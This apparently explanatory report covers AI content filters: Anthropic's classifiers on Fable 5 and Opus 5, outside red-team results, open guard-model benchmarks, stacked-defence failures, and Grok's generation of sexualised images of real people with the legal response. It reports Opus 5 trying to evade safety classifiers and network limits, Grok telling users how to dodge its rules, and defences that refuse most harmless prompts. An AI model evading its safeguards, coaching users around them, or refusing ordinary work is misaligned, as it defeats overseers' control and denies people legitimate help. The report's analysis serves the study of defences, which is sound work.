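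Judging the request and the answer together helps when an answer looks harmless on its own. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked various versions of the new system.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5: the same weights with different filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, which makes it possible to see what the filters change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 explains that both have the same weights. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for four subjects:

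- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers
- the development of frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them

When one of these classifiers flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user. At release, this was Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable 5. For developers who connect to Fable 5 directly, a flagged request is blocked by default and they receive a message giving the category, but they can choose to have another model answer. Within two days of publishing the system card, Anthropic changed its filter for AI development so that it also handed requests to Opus.

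The cybersecurity filter uses the two-stage design. A probe screens all traffic, a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the filter mostly on long tasks in which Claude uses software tools over many steps, because it considers those tasks the main route to widespread abuse.

In one test, Claude had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns, so Claude had often done some work before the filter stopped it. The filter also triggered in all of Anthropic's other cybersecurity tests, so the company reports no separate scores for Fable 5 and treats its cybersecurity abilities as equal to those of Opus 4.8.

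The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore measures the capability that Fable 5's users cannot reach. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4 per cent), compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8.

The extra filters had little visible effect on other subjects. In a test with sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 refused 0.03 per cent and Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent without Anthropic's standard instructions. But the test presumably doesn't count a request as refused if the filter wrongly flags it and Opus 4.8 answers it, so a low refusal rate is a poor guide to how often security engineers or biologists get the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and says it will work on precision later.

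### Opus 5: leaving out the specialised training

Claude Opus 5 followed in July, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not specifically train this model for cybersecurity tasks, and attributes any skill in this area to general improvement. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws, but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Anthropic still put nearly the same cybersecurity filters on Opus 5 as on Fable 5. A model that can read and write complicated programs will be able to find some of their flaws, even without special training. *Deep Ignorance* removed material from the training data, whereas Anthropic only left out extra practice, and the ordinary programming material presumably remained.

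The filters on Opus 5 are looser in one respect, as they let the model look for flaws in source code for any user. They still block it from searching for flaws in compiled programs, the form that customers receive, because attackers do this more often than defenders. For biology and chemistry, Opus 5 has the same protections as Opus 4.8 because Anthropic judges it less dangerous than Mythos 5 in these subjects.

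Anthropic also found that Opus 5 sometimes tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses that Anthropic monitored, and the model made them while trying to finish a user's task. A filter therefore has to withstand attempts by the model as well as by the person using it.

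### What outside testers achieved

Anthropic had several groups attack the cybersecurity filters before and during Fable 5's release. Some tested Fable 5, and others tested Opus 4.8 with very similar filters.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests within hours, then some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
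| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting one approach, about five on another | One working Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5 per cent of tasks completed, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual filters |

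The public bug bounty was a weaker test than its size suggests. Attempts averaged 36 seconds, which implies that many were quick tries. Participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model, or go back a step after a block. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 published jailbreaks. But AISI's experts got answers to single requests within hours, so resistance to published jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to skilled people who develop their own.

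AISI's results were interim, and it was still working on the longer tasks when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the time it had taken should not be used to compare Fable 5's filters with others. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim that they are unbreakable. It promises to update them quickly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. If the person who finds a jailbreak keeps it secret, Anthropic is less likely to learn about it and update the filters.

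### Open classifiers

Developers without Anthropic's resources can download a classifier. The best known is Llama Guard, from Meta, which sorts requests and answers into safe and unsafe according to a written policy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared several on public test sets using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The score is high only if the classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

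| Classifier | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict reading of its labels | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose reading | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| RealGuard, 8 billion | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

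If Llama Guard 4's precision and recall on requests were equal, it would miss about a third of the harmful requests, and about a third of the requests it flagged would be harmless. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in these test sets, so a larger share of the flagged requests would be harmless there. RealGuard is the researchers' own classifier, so its position near the top needs independent confirmation. The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model with its labels read in two ways, which changes its score on requests by more than seven points.

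Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defences on six small open-weight models. Llama Guard hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, but it also blocked little. On Meta's Llama 3.1, it reduced the share of unsafe requests that the model answered from 7.5 to 6 per cent. Self-Defend, which examines a request before the model answers, cut that share from 28 to 1 per cent on a model from Mistral, but it also raised the share of prompts that the model fully refused in a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words from 0.4 to 80.8 per cent.

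Some defences also appeared to make the models worse at legitimate work. With Llama Guard, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 53 to 15 per cent on health questions and from 31 to 9 per cent on law questions, while its accuracy on mathematics was unaffected. A classifier that lets nearly all ordinary conversation through seems unlikely to block most questions about law. Two quite different defences also left the same model at 9 per cent on law, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers scored the answers.

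Overhead also varied. Llama Guard needed among the most extra input text. SmoothLLM, which runs a request through the model several times, raised delay and energy use by more than 400 per cent on Llama 3.1.

### Whether stacked filters fail together

Sharma and colleagues compare their two classifiers and Claude's own training to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose two filters let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is:

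*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the filters' failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, the share rises to 6.4 per cent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven defences on Vicuna, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The defences included a guard model (a classifier of the Llama Guard type), two probes, a filter for improbable text and a system prompt that encourages refusal. They used software to optimise attacks against each defence and then against the whole stack.

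| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Refused in a second harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| The six other layers | 57% | 82% | not tested |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The six extra layers did not measurably improve security over the guard model alone, and they made the system almost useless. The full stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no layer had refused on its own, because some layers change the prompt or answer that other layers then see. Adding up the layers' separate results also underestimated how many attacks would succeed. For the six layers without the guard model, it predicted 47 per cent, but the actual figure was 57 per cent.

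The defences tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but the experiment could not show that similar mechanisms were the cause. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model agreed on which requests succeeded about as closely as any pair of defences did, largely because Vicuna produced some kinds of harmful answer more readily than others. When the researchers gave all seven layers the same 800 attack prompts, four of them changed almost nothing, so those four would fail together however they worked.

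The guard model's strength also depended on the attack method. A different method with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the first. A filter's published success rate therefore applies only to the kinds of attack its testers tried.

One probe distinguished ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones well (an AUC of 0.93), but it blocked none of the optimised attacks on Vicuna and 49 per cent on a model with stronger safety training. Anthropic's probes may do much better, since the company repeatedly added new attacks to the training data for its cybersecurity filter, and the outside tests of Fable 5 covered the whole system. But in Anthropic's two-stage design, if an attacker gets past the probe, the stronger classifier never checks the exchange.

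### Blocked researchers and copied weights

The filters on Fable 5 deliberately block some legitimate work. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter covers activities that serve both attack and defence, and one outside tester, ALICE, found that it treated borderline cases inconsistently. The filters may hinder biologists more. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare expertise in making new weapons. But the task was to protect a food crop, and a strict biology filter is likely to interrupt such work.

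Anthropic mainly deals with filters that block legitimate work by giving vetted users fewer restrictions. Mythos 5's partners in software security can use it without the cybersecurity filters, and the company is introducing a similar programme for biologists with approved purposes. It directs other security professionals to Opus 4.8, with fewer restrictions for those who pass its verification programme. Anthropic also passes blocked requests to Opus, so most users still get some kind of answer. It can narrow a filter that blocks too much, as it did when it let Opus 5 search source code for flaws.

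Vetting helps established organisations most. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a scientist in a country that Anthropic knows little about will find it harder to prove good intentions than a large security company will. Anthropic also decides who qualifies. Another concern is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in what the filter on AI development blocks, since the filter stops customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic's terms already forbade this, and the company says it does not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It expects the filter not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

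Like any inference-time filter, the classifiers also give no protection once a developer releases or loses the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It relies on its security controls to prevent this, and does not currently believe that such states are prioritizing an attempt. A thief who copied Opus 5 would also escape its filters, but would get a model far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

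## Grok in early 2026: sexual images from a public image generator

Anthropic's classifiers block more requests than the company would like, whereas Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, blocked too few. Around the turn of 2026, people on Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, which it posted publicly. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, so the later lawsuits name SpaceX.

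### The editing feature

Users can reach Grok through its app and website, or by addressing its account in a post on X. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that xAI launched an image-editing feature in late December 2025. The state of Virginia says in a lawsuit that xAI opened its image tools to all users that month (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*). A user needed only a photograph and a few words to make an image of a child undressed or in a sexual pose (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

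Users could make these images without the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic's testers spent thousands of hours looking for. Virginia and Oregon, which has also sued, allege that xAI promoted a "spicy mode" that could turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude image or video. Stricter filtering of training data would probably not have prevented this, because image models can combine subjects they learned separately, and users supplied the person's likeness with the request.

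### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a smaller study by Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics.

| | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Material | Images that Grok generated and posted on X | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok |
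| Main finding | About 3 million sexualised images | 53 per cent showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these people appeared to be women |
| Apparent minors | About 23,000 images | 2 per cent, counting anyone who looked 18 or younger |

CCDH's figures amount to about 190 sexualised images a minute, and one of an apparent child every 41 seconds. These are estimates, and CCDH could judge age only by appearance. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum and apparent age as a legal finding. But even if CCDH's estimate was ten times too high, Grok would have posted about 2,300 sexualised images of apparent children in 11 days.

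The AI Forensics figures are harder to interpret. "Minimal attire" presumably includes beach pictures that people asked Grok to make of themselves. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and the youngest group included 18-year-olds, who are adults. Posts that mention Grok are not a random sample of its output. The two studies support the claim that Grok made sexual images on a large scale, but give only a rough idea of how many were illegal.

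Neither study covers what people made in Grok's own app and kept or shared elsewhere. CCDH also found that nearly 30 per cent of the Grok-generated images of children it had identified were still available on X a week later, according to the Russian news report *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026).

### What xAI changed, and what testers still got

In January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tools, but the paywall itself did not restrict what subscribers could request. Virginia alleges that subscribers could still make sexualised images of real people, and that xAI was now profiting from those images.

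In mid-January xAI restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Grok still produced sexualised images when Reuters tested it in early February, even when the testers told it that the people shown had not consented (The Straits Times, *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX*).

Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, ran the next check. On 9 March it uploaded a single photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video back. On the same day, xAI and X wrote to Offlimits and categorically denied that Grok could do this. At a court hearing three days later, their lawyers said that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January.

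The safeguards also varied between versions of Grok. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, says in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service in January. Virginia alleges that people could still make non-consensual images in the standalone app and on the website. Both accounts could be true if the block worked only in some countries. Virginia's investigators also reported that Grok applied its rules unevenly and sometimes told users how to get around them.

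Blocking new images does not remove existing ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit images.

These checks show that the safeguards failed, but only xAI has the logs that would show how often. The AI Forensics study ends on 1 January and CCDH's estimate on 8 January, both before the main restrictions, so they cannot show how much those restrictions helped. The number of new images may have fallen a great deal after that.

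### Consent is not visible in a picture

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself to an image generator and asks it to put her in a bikini, and a stranger makes the same request with the same photograph. A filter that receives only the photograph and the text must give both requests the same score. Across pairs of requests that differ only in consent, it therefore blocks the same share of legitimate requests as abusive ones.

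An operator can refuse all such edits of real people, as xAI eventually said it did in some places. The loss to legitimate users seems modest, since a user who cannot change the clothes in a photograph loses less than a biologist who cannot ask Claude about a virus. The operator can instead look for evidence outside the picture, for instance by checking that the user is the person shown. The Amsterdam court that heard Offlimits' case noted that Grok had made the video without verifying consent. Identity checks would require users to hand over more personal data, and some people would cheat.

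The difficulty of detecting consent explains only part of the failure. In the Reuters test, users typed that the person did not consent, and Grok still complied. Consent is irrelevant to sexual images of children, which a filter should block regardless of who asks. Blocking them is difficult because it requires judging age, and even the best automatic methods that Creţu and colleagues tested made many mistakes. An operator that refused to sexualise any real person would not need to judge the age of the people in uploaded photographs.

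xAI chose instead to vary the filter by place. A block "where it's illegal" depends on the location of the person making the request, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. If Grok refuses users in Britain, someone elsewhere can still undress a British woman and post the result on X. A user in Britain may also be able to hide their location.

### Who is responsible

xAI and X have mainly argued that the blame lies with users. At the start of January X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. In July xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, which Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls the first such case. By late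 November it had sued at least two people. The company also says that it tightened its protections promptly when it learned of the misuse, and that it works with the police.

In the Dutch case, xAI's lawyers argued that nobody can guarantee to prevent all abuse and that a court should not punish the company for what malicious users do, according to CNA's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images*. They are right that no filter is perfect, and Anthropic does not claim that its own is. But Offlimits needed only one photograph, so the case did not depend on whether Grok could withstand a sophisticated attack. The court also pointed out that xAI claimed both that such images were now impossible and that it could not give a complete guarantee. It held that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images.

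Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. His accusation reflects a reasonable worry, since a company that faces large fines for illegal images may also block lawful ones. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political, and treated this as a sign of missing guardrails. Some of those pictures may have been satire of the kind a free press would publish. The censorship argument is much weaker for pictures of private individuals without their clothes.

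Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok users made. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a court order for permanent safeguards. xAI argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach a person's privacy. The images use her real face without permission, though they reveal nothing about her actual body. The Amsterdam court held that fake undressed images of this kind break European data protection law.

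### Regulators in Britain, Europe, America and Asia

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a site (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By October it had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision. Ofcom cannot investigate how people make images in Grok's standalone service, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. It has negotiated changes to that service, including a block on pornographic images for people with British internet addresses.

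Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that the regulator had not known what Grok had done "until we got into the investigation" (*The work of Ofcom*, transcript, 2026). Unlike campaigners and journalists, Ofcom could compel X to hand over information.

In the week before Ofcom acted, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later in January, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The case was still open in early December 2026. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025,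 but for deceptive design and other matters unrelated to Grok's images, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026).

Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave new AI tools out of their risk assessments.

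On 26 March, a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Each defendant that fails to comply faces a penalty of €100,000 a day. Anews' *Dutch court bans Grok from generating nonconsensual undressed images* (2026) reports that the penalties are capped at €10 million, a limit that a company ignoring the order would reach within 100 days. Grok can hardly tell from a photograph where someone lives, so Offlimits' lawyer argues that xAI has to remove the function everywhere.

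On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue, using their consumer protection laws. They claim the companies misled the public about Grok's safety, and the defendants have yet to respond in court. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation. More than a dozen individuals have also sued. Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that let people make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 1 August. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI tried and failed to stop the law.

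Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on the entire Grok service. A government can impose such a ban without investigating how the service's filter works, but the ban also blocks every harmless use.

### The European ban on intimate deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and member states agreed on the ban in May as part of a package of amendments to the Act, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes the ban to outrage over Grok.

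Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that nobody may sell, deploy or use a system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

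General image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The law makes consent decisive, but a filter cannot detect consent. A provider could comply most simply by refusing to make intimate images of any real person. The ban may also not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, since a picture of a woman in a bikini does not show her intimate parts or a sexual act. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the rules apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

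Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can file complaints or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services.

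A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to test a law, but the finding is consistent with Vergnolle's doubt that Europe needed a new prohibition. The Digital Services Act already applied to X when Grok began posting these images, and after almost a year the Commission had not reached a decision.
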